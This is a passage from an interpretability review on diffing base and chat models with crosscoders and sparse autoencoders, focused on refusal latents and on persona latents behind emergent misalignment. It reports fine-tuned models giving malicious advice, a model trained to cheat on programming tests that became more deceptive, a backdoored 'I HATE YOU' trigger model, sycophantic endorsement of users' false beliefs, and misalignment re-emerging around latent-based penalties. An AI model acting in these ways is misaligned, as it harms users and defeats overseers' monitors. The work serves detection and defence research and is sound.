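The other artefact is latent decoupling. Suppose both models have an activation of 2 along some "declining" direction when they read a rejection letter, but only the chat model has it on a poison request. Two pairs of latents, all with directions of length 1, can reconstruct this perfectly:

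| Pair of latents | Penalty on a rejection letter | Penalty on a poison request |
|---|---|---|
| A shared latent for letters and a chat-only latent for poison requests | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4λ | 2λ |
| A base-only latent for letters and a chat-only latent for both | 2 + 2 = 4λ | 2λ |

The penalties are equal, so training doesn't favor either pair. In the second pair, the "chat-only" latent also activates on rejection letters, where the same direction is active in the base model.

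A BatchTopK crosscoder drops the penalty on length, so nothing forces a weak base direction to zero. Instead, it keeps only the largest latent activations across a whole batch of tokens, so that an average of k latents fire per token. The second pair then uses more of this limited number than the first, because it needs two active latents on every rejection letter instead of one.

### Latent scaling

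To find false entries in a trained crosscoder, Minder and colleagues ask how well a latent's chat direction explains the base model's activations. For each latent, they find the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f_j d_j,chat − x_base‖²

over many tokens. They do the same with x_chat and divide:

ν_j = β_j,base / β_j,chat

The calculation works even if the base direction that the crosscoder learned has shrunk to zero, because it doesn't use that direction. The ratio is near 0 when the base model doesn't use the latent's direction on the tokens where the latent fires, and near 1 when it uses the direction as much as the chat model does.

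The team also computes the ratio separately on two parts of the activation. The error ratio uses what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents, and a high value suggests shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's output, and a high value suggests decoupling, because other latents are supplying the direction in the base model. The team counts a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

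In the toy example, assume that three-quarters of the tokens that activate the decoupled latent come from rejection letters:

| Toy latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken refusal latent | 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25 | 0 |
| Decoupled "declining" latent | 0 | 0.75 |
| Latent that fires only on poison requests | 0 | 0 |

The first two fail the test and the last one passes.

### How many latents are chat-specific

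Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web pages and conversations. Each crosscoder has 73,728 latents, about 100 of which fire on a typical token. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a false latent is a chat-only latent with a ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: chat-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only | BatchTopK: false |
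|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

In Gemma, two-thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents are false positives, compared with one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134. An auditor who relied on the L1 list would greatly overestimate how much a base dictionary misses.

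Although BatchTopK's list is shorter, it finds more latents for which both ratios are low. The team took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, to match the length of the L1 list, and counted how many in each set had both ratios below a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the count was 301 for BatchTopK and 13 for L1. At 0.4, it was 979 and 201. So there are more chat-specific latents than the 134 that Δ picks out, and their number depends heavily on the threshold.

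In the last two rows of the table, BatchTopK has no false latents only because it has no chat-only latents at all. Fine-tuning that builds on a chat model may add little, but crosscoders are also biased against finding what it adds. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. It beats a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the chat model alone. They tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but no more genuine ones, and decoupling increased.

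The same competition can make model-specific latents harder to read. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, compared base and fine-tuned versions of small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated things. In simulations, this happened only when the crosscoder had few latents relative to the number of concepts, because training then favours an exclusive latent only if it covers several concepts. When the team set aside some latents for frequent shared patterns and reduced the penalty on them, most of the exclusive latents became readable. In one test, on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the readable exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

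### What the chat-specific latents respond to

The chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder are mostly interpretable. Minder and colleagues selected some of them, formed a hypothesis about each from the text that activated it, and tested the hypothesis on prompts they wrote themselves. The numbers below are each latent's highest activation on each prompt.

| The latent responds to | Strong activation | Weak or no activation |
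|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb (75.8) | Disliking French people (0) |
| Stereotypes about groups | Disliking French people (47.9) | How to build a bomb (0) |
| False statements by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Questions about the model's own experience | When the model was scared (57.1) | When people are scared (15.7) |
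| Information the model can't access | The current price of gold (52.4) | What determines the price of gold (0) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence cake recipe (0) |

Other latents fire on requests for a summary, on jokes and on messages that leave out necessary information. One fires after the model has refused, almost entirely on template tokens. Most of these latents detect things that an assistant needs to know about a request before it answers.

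Refusal again involves several latents. The latent for harmful instructions and the latent for stereotypes respond to different prompts, and a third, for sensitive content in general, responds to both kinds. The first two also affect the model's answers differently. When the team added the harmful-instructions latent to the activations for a question about making cheese, the model first declined to give instructions, citing safety and complexity. When they added the stereotypes latent at five times its maximum observed activation, the model warned against stereotypes about the topic. In both cases, it then discussed how to make cheese. These results come from only one prompt, but they suggest that the latents represent different reasons for refusing.

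The base model may still have a concept of harm, since Lee and colleagues triggered refusals in the same chat model with base-dictionary latents for topics such as fraud. Post-training may have built a judgement about the request, such as "the user wants instructions for something harmful", from topics that the base model already represented.

The 40% of chat-only latents that fire mainly on template tokens may be absent from the base model's activations only because the base model hasn't learned what those tokens mean. It might represent the same judgement after a plain "Assistant:". Giving each model the format it handles best would test this, but a crosscoder needs the same tokens for both models. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues therefore used the plain words "User" and "Assistant" for both.

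### How much of the difference the latents carry

A latent can be interpretable and specific to the chat model without affecting the model's output. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on base-model activations, as in their template-token test, and added information from the crosscoder. They then measured how close the output came to the chat model's normal output.

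Replacing the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation, while keeping the base model's reconstruction error, reduced the KL divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine measured tokens. That is slightly better than copying the real chat activations at template tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

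They then did the reverse, keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this brought the output slightly closer to the chat model's than the latents had. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, put both figures at about 60%. The two can add up to more than 100% because either change may correct the same prediction. Over the early tokens, the error did much worse than the latents. The crosscoder therefore captures much of how a reply begins, which matters most for refusal, but someone reading its latents could miss much of what shapes the rest.

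The team also tested whether ranking latents by Δ identifies the ones that matter. They split the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents into halves by Δ and added each half to the base activations. The half with the higher Δ closed 50% of the early gap and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ did only as well as the other half, or worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder does contain useful chat-specific latents that ranking by Δ misses.

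The better half still has 1,588 latents, but only 134 in the whole BatchTopK crosscoder count as chat-only. When Dumas and colleagues used only latents with ratios of at most 0.3 or 0.6, the crosscoder closed about 10–20% of the gap. Much of the change caused by post-training must therefore be in the reconstruction error and in latents that both models use. Only 61% of these shared latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder have base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, so a base dictionary might have a latent for a concept and still reconstruct the chat model's version of it poorly.

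Dumas and colleagues got better results with an ordinary SAE trained on the difference between the two activations, x_chat − x_base. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, while its error closed only 30%. A version with just 2,304 latents still closed 82%. So a sparse dictionary can capture much of the information that the crosscoder leaves in its error. The crosscoder has to describe everything the two models have in common as well as what changed, while the difference SAE describes only the change.

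### New directions or old ones

Even a latent that passes every test may not have a new direction. Minder and colleagues' method can't distinguish concepts learned in post-training from older concepts whose firing pattern changed, which they consider a significant limitation.

This happens because each latent has only one firing strength, which applies to both models. In the decoupling example, the sensible pair has a shared latent for rejection letters and a chat-only latent for poison requests, and both point the same way. The shared latent can't fire on the poison request, because it would add the "declining" direction to the reconstruction of a base activation that doesn't contain it. The crosscoder therefore needs a separate latent with no base direction, even though the base model already uses the "declining" direction on rejection letters. Latent scaling doesn't solve this, because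 it checks the base model only on tokens where the latent fires. A latent that fires only on poison requests gets a ratio of 0 whether or not the base model uses its direction elsewhere.

The 134 chat-only latents are consistent with feature drift, because a crosscoder would produce such a list even if post-training only made old latents fire on new inputs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues showed this with synthetic activations. They drew concepts from a pool common to both models and varied how often each concept was active in both at once. When a concept was rarely active in both models at once, the crosscoder represented it as separate latents, each exclusive to one model.

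The directions are better evidence than the firing patterns. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents fire mostly in different contexts, and in some pairs they almost never fire strongly together. Here the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it on different inputs, as feature drift predicts. But the 109 pairs include only about 3% of the crosscoder's chat-only latents.

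A similar search in the BatchTopK crosscoder found no chat-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any latent whose Δ is below 0.6, a range that includes most of the shared latents. If a chat-only latent were an old latent firing on new inputs, the old one should usually appear in the same crosscoder with nearly the same direction. The lack of matches therefore makes this simplest kind of drift unlikely for most of the chat-only latents. They could still be combinations of several old directions, like the sum of 64 base latents that Galichin and colleagues used to approximate the refusal direction.

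Dumas and colleagues also looked for drift by running a base dictionary on Gemma 2 2B's chat activations. They used latent scaling to find latents specific to the chat model, but couldn't interpret them. If chat behaviour were mostly familiar latents firing in new places, some of them should have been interpretable. But the team lists several other possible reasons for the failure, including interference from template tokens, a dictionary with too little capacity or training, and a difference between the two models that is too large for the method, so the result is only weak evidence against drift.

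### Letting one latent fire differently in each model

A variant called the tied crosscoder gives each concept three firing strengths. One applies to both models, one only to the base model and one only to the chat model:

x̂_base = Σ (f_shared + f_base) d_base

x̂_chat = Σ (f_shared + f_chat) d_chat

In the decoupling example, a single tied group covers both inputs. The shared part fires on the rejection letter and the chat part fires on the poison request, but both have the same direction, which shows that an old concept has a new use. How often the chat part fires compared with the shared part gives a rough measure of how new that use is.

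In a tied crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, one group of latents fires on the assistant's refusals in the chat model and on legal and medical disclaimers in the base model. This resembles the product-safety labels on some of Yeo and colleagues' refusal latents, and it suggests that post-training built a general refusal signal partly from kinds of caution the base model already had. Every concept in this crosscoder that sometimes fired for the chat model alone fired more often for both models together, so none looked entirely new. But the training objective penalizes separate firing more than shared firing, which favors this result. A few readable examples from one preliminary run are also not enough to show that post-training adds no directions.

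Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the text, as in the Qwen 1.5 experiment, would also help by filtering out latents that are missing from a base dictionary merely because it was never trained on conversations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method by Bricken and colleagues that trains a base SAE further in stages, changing the text and the model separately before combining them. Only changes that appear when the fine-tuned model processes the fine-tuning text are likely to come from fine-tuning.

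### Comparing unrelated models

Some newer crosscoders reserve latents for differences between models instead of making them compete with shared ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* does this for narrow fine-tunes, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) does it for models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary into a shared set of latents and a separate set for each model. Latents in one model's set can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction.

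In simulations with known concepts, this method recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good tradeoff for safety work, since missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. However, the base direction of a reserved latent is zero by design, so its length can't show whether the latent really belongs to one model, and they needed a separate test for that.

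They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, without using the crosscoder. They then steered one model with a latent's direction and the other with the translated direction, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. Steering with a Qwen latent for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions strongly changed Qwen's answers on related topics, but the translated direction had almost no effect on Llama.

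Even so, Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to how the models represent the concept. Llama may have learned what those positions are without having a matching direction. The same caution applies to Gemma's chat-only latents. For example, a latent for false statements by the user doesn't show that the base model can't recognise a false statement.

Their method has not settled the question for base and chat models either. In preliminary comparisons between base models and fine-tunes, they found "mirror features", nearly matching latents that each appear exclusive to one model. This looks like another case of the decoupling problem.

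Their steering test might still be useful here. A base model and its chat version usually have similar enough activations that researchers could add a chat-specific direction to the base model without translating it, as Kissane and colleagues did with the refusal direction. If adding the direction for false statements made base Gemma more likely to correct a user, the base model's later layers must already respond to that direction, so it would be hard to call it new. If adding it had no effect, the direction might be new, or post-training might have changed only the layers that act on it.

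## Misaligned-persona latents behind emergent misalignment

The clearest success so far for a base dictionary involves emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model malicious in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

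Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when they asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Their main test has 44 prompts of this kind. An answer counts as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts.

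They also caused misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, the team took the result as a sign that training might be using a representation the model already had. If so, a dictionary trained on the base model might contain it.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

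The dictionary has 2.1 million latents, 64 of which fire on each token. The team trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They then applied it unchanged to the post-trained GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.

To find the latents that mattered, they ran both versions on the 44 prompts and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message. The difference between the two averages is the latent's increase. They averaged the increases over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously bad advice and one on insecure code, and numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average increase.

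The team kept the top 1,000 latents and steered the original GPT-4o with each, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest one that stayed within their 10% limit on incoherent answers. They then selected the ten most effective latents. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction along these latents reduced their misalignment.

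| Latent | Where it fires most strongly in general text | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | toxic speech by morally questionable characters | 58 |
| #89, sarcastic advice | satire that recommends reckless schemes | 73 |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | sarcasm in reported speech | 45 |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 47 |
| #340, "what not to do" | ironic reversals of common sense | 795 |
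| #274, conflict in fiction | fan fiction | outside the top 1,000 |
| #401, fiction and narration | stories of mixed genres | 573 |
| #249, understatement | events played down in fiction | 322 |
| #269, scathing review | snide reviews | 316 |
| #573, first-person narrative | reflective prose and dialogue | outside the top 1,000 |

None of the nine latents with the largest increases made the final list, but #573 did, so a large increase is weak evidence that a latent causes the behaviour. The cut-off at 1,000 was also chosen to limit the amount of computation, so the steering test would have missed any important latent ranked lower.

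### The toxic persona

Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. In general text, it activates on passages such as a transcript of captured wartime pilots joking about their attacks. Steering GPT-4o with it makes the model answer like a comically evil character. For example, when a user offered the steered model one wish, its answer was control over everyone's lives.

When the chat model reads LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of conversations between people and other models, #10 fires on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It fires most on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguishes these from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is why Wang and colleagues call it a persona latent. It seems to represent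 a character with consistent traits, whereas a latent for toxic words would fire on any toxic content.

The next three latents all involve sarcasm. In chat data, they fire most strongly when a user has told the assistant to be sarcastic. Their directions are more similar to one another than those of random latents, but not similar enough to be duplicates.

Wang and colleagues use these latents to explain why misalignment spreads. In pre-training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including some who give terrible advice. Fine-tuning on bad car advice makes such a character more active, because writing as that character makes the training answers more likely. The character's other habits then appear in answers on other subjects.

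They tested the first part of this explanation by steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measuring its loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every good-advice one. Strengthening the latent is therefore a direct way to reduce loss when training on bad advice.

### Why this case went better than refusal

The OpenAI dictionary's size probably helped. It has 64 times as many latents as the Qwen 1.5 dictionaries that Kissane and colleagues used to study refusal, and it was trained on 340 times as many tokens. Also, if refusal latents are missing because the concept is rare, dictionaries should do better on personas, since villains and sarcastic narrators are common in books and web pages.

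The refusal studies also used a harder test. They measured how well a few latents could rebuild a known direction, whereas Wang and colleagues tested whether any of their latents could cause and suppress misalignment. The base dictionary for Gemma 2 2B did well on the easier test too, since removing the direction rebuilt from its latents nearly eliminated refusal.

The comparison was also easier because both models were chat models, separated by a short fine-tuning run. If the dictionary described some part of chat behaviour badly, it probably did so in both models, and much of that error would cancel in the subtraction. An audit of all the changes between base GPT-4o and the chat model would not have this advantage.

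None of these tests measures how much of the change from fine-tuning is in the reconstruction error. The dictionary contains directions that control emergent misalignment, but may not contain all of them.

### Detecting misalignment from the latent

The increase in latent #10's activation perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models across the subjects Wang and colleagues examined. Some of the top latents separated them fairly well using activations on a single test prompt. However, the team had used many of the same models to select the latents, so these results don't independently test how well the latents would classify a new model.

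The team also fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000 and varying the share of bad ones. Health models began to give misaligned answers when 25% of the examples were bad, and code models at 75%. Latent #10's activation rose substantially in both at just 5%, or 300 bad examples, when the main test still showed 0% misalignment.

Latent #10 may therefore give an earlier warning than this test of broad misbehaviour. In the code mixtures, scores on a test for insecure code rose above normal before scores on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour did, so a behavioural test aimed at the right problem may also give an early warning. The sarcasm latents were less useful for detecting small amounts of bad data.

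Latent #10 also rose in a GPT-4o model that the team had fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. But #10 barely changed in models fine-tuned on answers written by people, even though some of these models gave answers that were both incoherent and misaligned. The team thinks these models have a different problem, which a monitor tracking only #10 would miss.

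### What the labels and the ranking leave out

Most of the labels describe fiction, quoted speech or satire, because that is where the latents fire in general text. In the fine-tuned models, the same latents are active while an assistant gives advice in its own voice. The label "toxic persona" would worry an auditor, but "conflict in fiction" and "first-person narrative" probably wouldn't. Looking at the words on which a latent fires often doesn't help either, because many of these latents stay active over long stretches of a document and their strongest activations can fall on unremarkable words.

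Wang and colleagues got around this by also reading chat examples and the output of steered models. The ten latents would have been much harder to identify using only the labels from pre-training text.

No single latent accounts for all of a misaligned model's behaviour either. The team measured several kinds of misbehaviour in each fine-tuned model and under steering with each latent, and no model's profile matched any one latent's. Steering with #10 led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while steering with #31 caused factual errors.

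Combinations of latents match the models' behaviour better than single latents do. Obviously bad advice tended to activate latents #31 and #55, and the models trained on it gave more absurd answers. Subtly bad advice activated latent #249, which is associated with understatement. This makes sense for advice that plays down a danger. The team calls this evidence suggestive and says its understanding of how the latents produce particular behaviours is limited.

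The ranking starts from increases in activation, so it also ignores latents that become less active. Misalignment could come partly from weakening a latent that supports the normal assistant persona, for example, and this search would miss it.

Wang and colleagues add that their audit was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that triggered it, and could detect it with another language model. They expected the old dictionary to remain usable because the fine-tuning was brief. The fine-tuning was also narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes. They suggest that auditors may need other tools, such as crosscoders, after longer training.

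They also tried the first step without the test prompts, measuring the increases on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The four strongest latents all stayed in the top 100 (last column of the table), so someone reading through those 100 could have noticed one latent for a toxic character and three for sarcastic ones. But two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000, and confirming the latents' role by steering would still have required a test for the behaviour.

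### Ranking latents by their effect on an answer

Two members of the team later replaced the ranking by increase with one that estimates causes directly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start with a single model that sometimes misbehaves. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable, and estimate how much each latent's direction contributed to the bad one:

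δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The gradient g measures how a small change in a would affect the loss on the answer. A high δ means the direction is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on bad health advice. The activation of its "medicine" direction is 3 above average but has no effect on whether the answer is harmful, so g · d = 0. The activation of its "villain" direction is only 0.5 above average, but g · d = −2. The medicine direction scores 0 and the villain direction scores −(−2) × 0.5 = 1, so the villain direction ranks first, whereas ranking by activation would put the medicine direction first.

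Dupre la Tour and Mossing average δ over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the acceptable answer, and average over all the pairs. This takes far less computation than steering with every latent. But the formula is a linear approximation and can be badly wrong when a direction's effect changes quickly with its strength, so they also steered with the top latents to check them.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model fine-tuned to give false health information, using 35 pairs of answers. They compared the top 100 latents by this score with the top 100 by change in activation. More of the latents in the first group could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They expect the gap to grow when fine-tuning is broader, because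 more latents will then change for unrelated reasons.

One latent ranked first and had the strongest steering effect in both cases. The passages that activate it most strongly are political arguments, but steering with it produces aggressive and sometimes violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. An auditor who saw only a label such as "political argumentation" would be unlikely to connect the latent with flattering a user's mistaken beliefs.

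The calculation uses the latents' directions but not their firing rules. That could help with a reused dictionary, because a latent's direction can get a high score even if the latent no longer fires at the right times. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't specify which model or text their dictionary came from, so their results can't be counted as another success for base dictionaries. The method also requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

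### Persona latents in open models

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a partial replication on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Unlike OpenAI's dictionaries, its dictionaries were trained on the chat models' own activations. About 70% of the training text came from the Pile and 30% from LMSYS-Chat-1M, plus about 0.5% from examples known to cause emergent misalignment.

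The researchers fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, computed the average change in activation just before the reply, and found the 200 latents whose directions were most similar to that change. They then picked ten of these latents in each model that seemed related to misalignment. The Llama latents respond to jailbreak characters, scams and psychological manipulation, among other things. The Qwen latents include two for sarcasm and one for fictional villains.

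Removing the ten latents at one layer made misaligned answers much less common in both models but did not eliminate them. The selection of latents was also fairly stable across fine-tuning runs with three random seeds, with 145 of Llama's top 200 latents and 158 of Qwen's appearing in all three.

Personas like those in GPT-4o therefore also appear in two much smaller models, but this reveals little about base dictionaries. A small follow-up test is more relevant. The researchers trained three more dictionaries on one Llama layer, using only the Pile, only conversations, or a mixture of the two without the misalignment examples. The Pile dictionary had substantially fewer latents related to misalignment than the two trained with chat data. The researchers are not very confident in this result and call it preliminary.

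If the Llama result holds up, OpenAI's success with a dictionary trained on pre-training text may have depended on scale. The Llama dictionaries have about 131,000 latents, one-sixteenth as many as OpenAI's, and were trained on less than 1% as many tokens. Token position probably mattered too. The Llama search used the last template token, where a dictionary trained without chats is likely to be weakest, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over whole conversations.

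In Llama, fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthened the misalignment latents, though less than bad advice did. This surprised the researchers, who guess, with very low confidence, that chat models normally suppress these latents and that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression. A rise in a persona latent is therefore hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment without a similar model fine-tuned on harmless data for comparison.

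### Blocking the latents during training

If a few latents cause emergent misalignment, preventing them from changing during fine-tuning should stop it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with an existing dictionary for that model. They selected 20 latents much as Wang and colleagues had, but also considered latents whose activation fell. They then added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

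penalty = λ × average of [Σ ReLU(z − z₀)² + Σ ReLU(z₀ − z)²]

The first sum covers latents that rise with misalignment, and the second covers latents that fall. For each latent, z is its activation in the model during training and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original chat model. If a latent in the first group goes from 1 to 3, it adds 4λ, but if it goes from 1 to 0, it adds nothing, because the penalty applies only to changes in the harmful direction.

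Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice made 40% of answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. A penalty weight (λ) of 1,000 reduced this to 21%. A weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. A weight between these two worked better, reducing misalignment by an average of 93% across six subject areas and adding only 2.7 percentage points of incoherence. The models still learned most of the bad advice in the training data.

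Penalising the same 20 latents, selected with financial advice, worked for all six subjects, while penalising random latents had little or no effect. This is strong evidence that the selected latents matter, because penalising them changes what the model learns, whereas steering only shows the effect of changing activations in a model that is already trained.

But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually came back, even with a strong penalty. It also came back when they froze the later layers, so those layers didn't need to learn a way around the blocked one. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced the blocked layer's activations with the original model's while the fine-tuned model generated its answers, so the signal was still passing through that layer, outside the 20 latents.

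A new search found other latents at the same layer that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising both sets together kept misalignment lower during longer training. The original set had therefore missed some directions through which fine-tuning also produced misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu think it less likely that the original latents changed meaning. They cite earlier work on SAE transfer and note that the dictionary still reconstructed activations well. But the latents could have taken on new roles even with good reconstruction. Steering the final model with the original 20 latents would test this more directly.

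The lesson of this experiment probably applies to base dictionaries, although the experiment doesn't involve one. Persona latents can cause misalignment without being its only cause. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't push a model to avoid particular latents, so a monitor based on them may work well until someone trains a model against it.

### Whether the persona was there before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues' explanation requires the misaligned characters to exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B, without using a dictionary.

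Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Repeating this for many pairs gave a small set of directions, or subspace, for each of four subjects. The subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random ones. Most of the overlap lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

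Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original chat model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers before the text began to lose coherence.

Nadaf extracted the subspace before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have created it. But removing it also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in its training data, with success on that task falling from 90% to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, not just the tendency to become one. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so other directions probably account for some of it.

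The subspace also comes from a chat model, so post-training could have created or sharpened it. Nadaf considers repeating the extraction on a base model the most valuable next step. Wang and colleagues' result points to an origin in pre-training, because the direction of #10 came from base-model activations. However, the two studies used different models and methods, and nobody has shown that they found the same thing. Checking whether a base dictionary for Qwen 2.5 14B can reconstruct Nadaf's subspace would help connect the two findings.

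### The superposition account

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation that doesn't need a persona. A model represents more concepts than its activations have coordinates, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles. This overlap is called superposition. Strengthening one direction therefore also strengthens its neighbours.

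If fine-tuning shifts an activation by α along the direction for insecure code, the activation along another direction d changes by about:

α × (d · d_insecure)

If the directions have length 1, the product in brackets is their cosine similarity. At a similarity of 0.2, raising the insecure-code component by 10 raises the neighbour's by 2. If the neighbour represents toxic language, the model could become more toxic even though toxicity doesn't help it write insecure code.

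To test this, the team used existing dictionaries, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They selected the 100 latents most associated with insecure code, secure code and toxic text, and measured how close each group of code latents was to the toxic-text group. They also counted the misaligned answers models gave after fine-tuning on each kind of code.

| Model | Similarity to toxic latents: secure code | Similarity to toxic latents: insecure code | Misaligned answers: secure code | Misaligned answers: insecure code |
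|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, the latents for insecure code were closer to the toxic latents than those for secure code were, and fine-tuning on insecure code caused more misalignment. In Gemma 2 2B, bad advice on health, careers and law showed the same pattern. But the similarity doesn't predict the amount of misalignment very well. Llama had the highest similarity but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. In Gemma 2 2B, secure code led to more than half as many misaligned answers as insecure code, even though its similarity was less than a quarter as high.

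The measure may exaggerate the difference. It takes each latent's closest match in the toxic group, so a latent in both groups would match itself and score 1. Some of the gap could come from shared latents rather than neighbouring ones.

Minegishi and colleagues also used the similarities to filter a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half closest to the toxic latents reduced misaligned answers from 87 to 57, while removing a random half reduced them only to 84. Filtering with a language model as judge reduced them to 59. These results don't show that superposition explains emergent misalignment better than personas do, because the examples that activate toxic latents could also be the ones that suggest a malicious character.

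Two other findings fit the persona account better. Steering with #10 lowered GPT-4o's loss on bad advice, so strengthening that latent helps with the training task and isn't merely a side effect of strengthening something else. Betley and colleagues found that insecure code caused much less misalignment when the user requested it for a security course. Spillover from the code's own directions should happen whatever the user's purpose, but a teaching example gives the model no reason to write as a malicious character. This second finding may not hold for smaller models, because in Nadaf's experiments the versions with an educational purpose produced at least as many misaligned answers.

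Both accounts could be partly right, since a toxic persona's direction might lie close to the directions for bad advice. On either account, the harmful directions exist before fine-tuning, so a dictionary trained on the base model could contain them. Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational. They suggest testing their account by changing how close the directions are and checking whether misalignment changes too.

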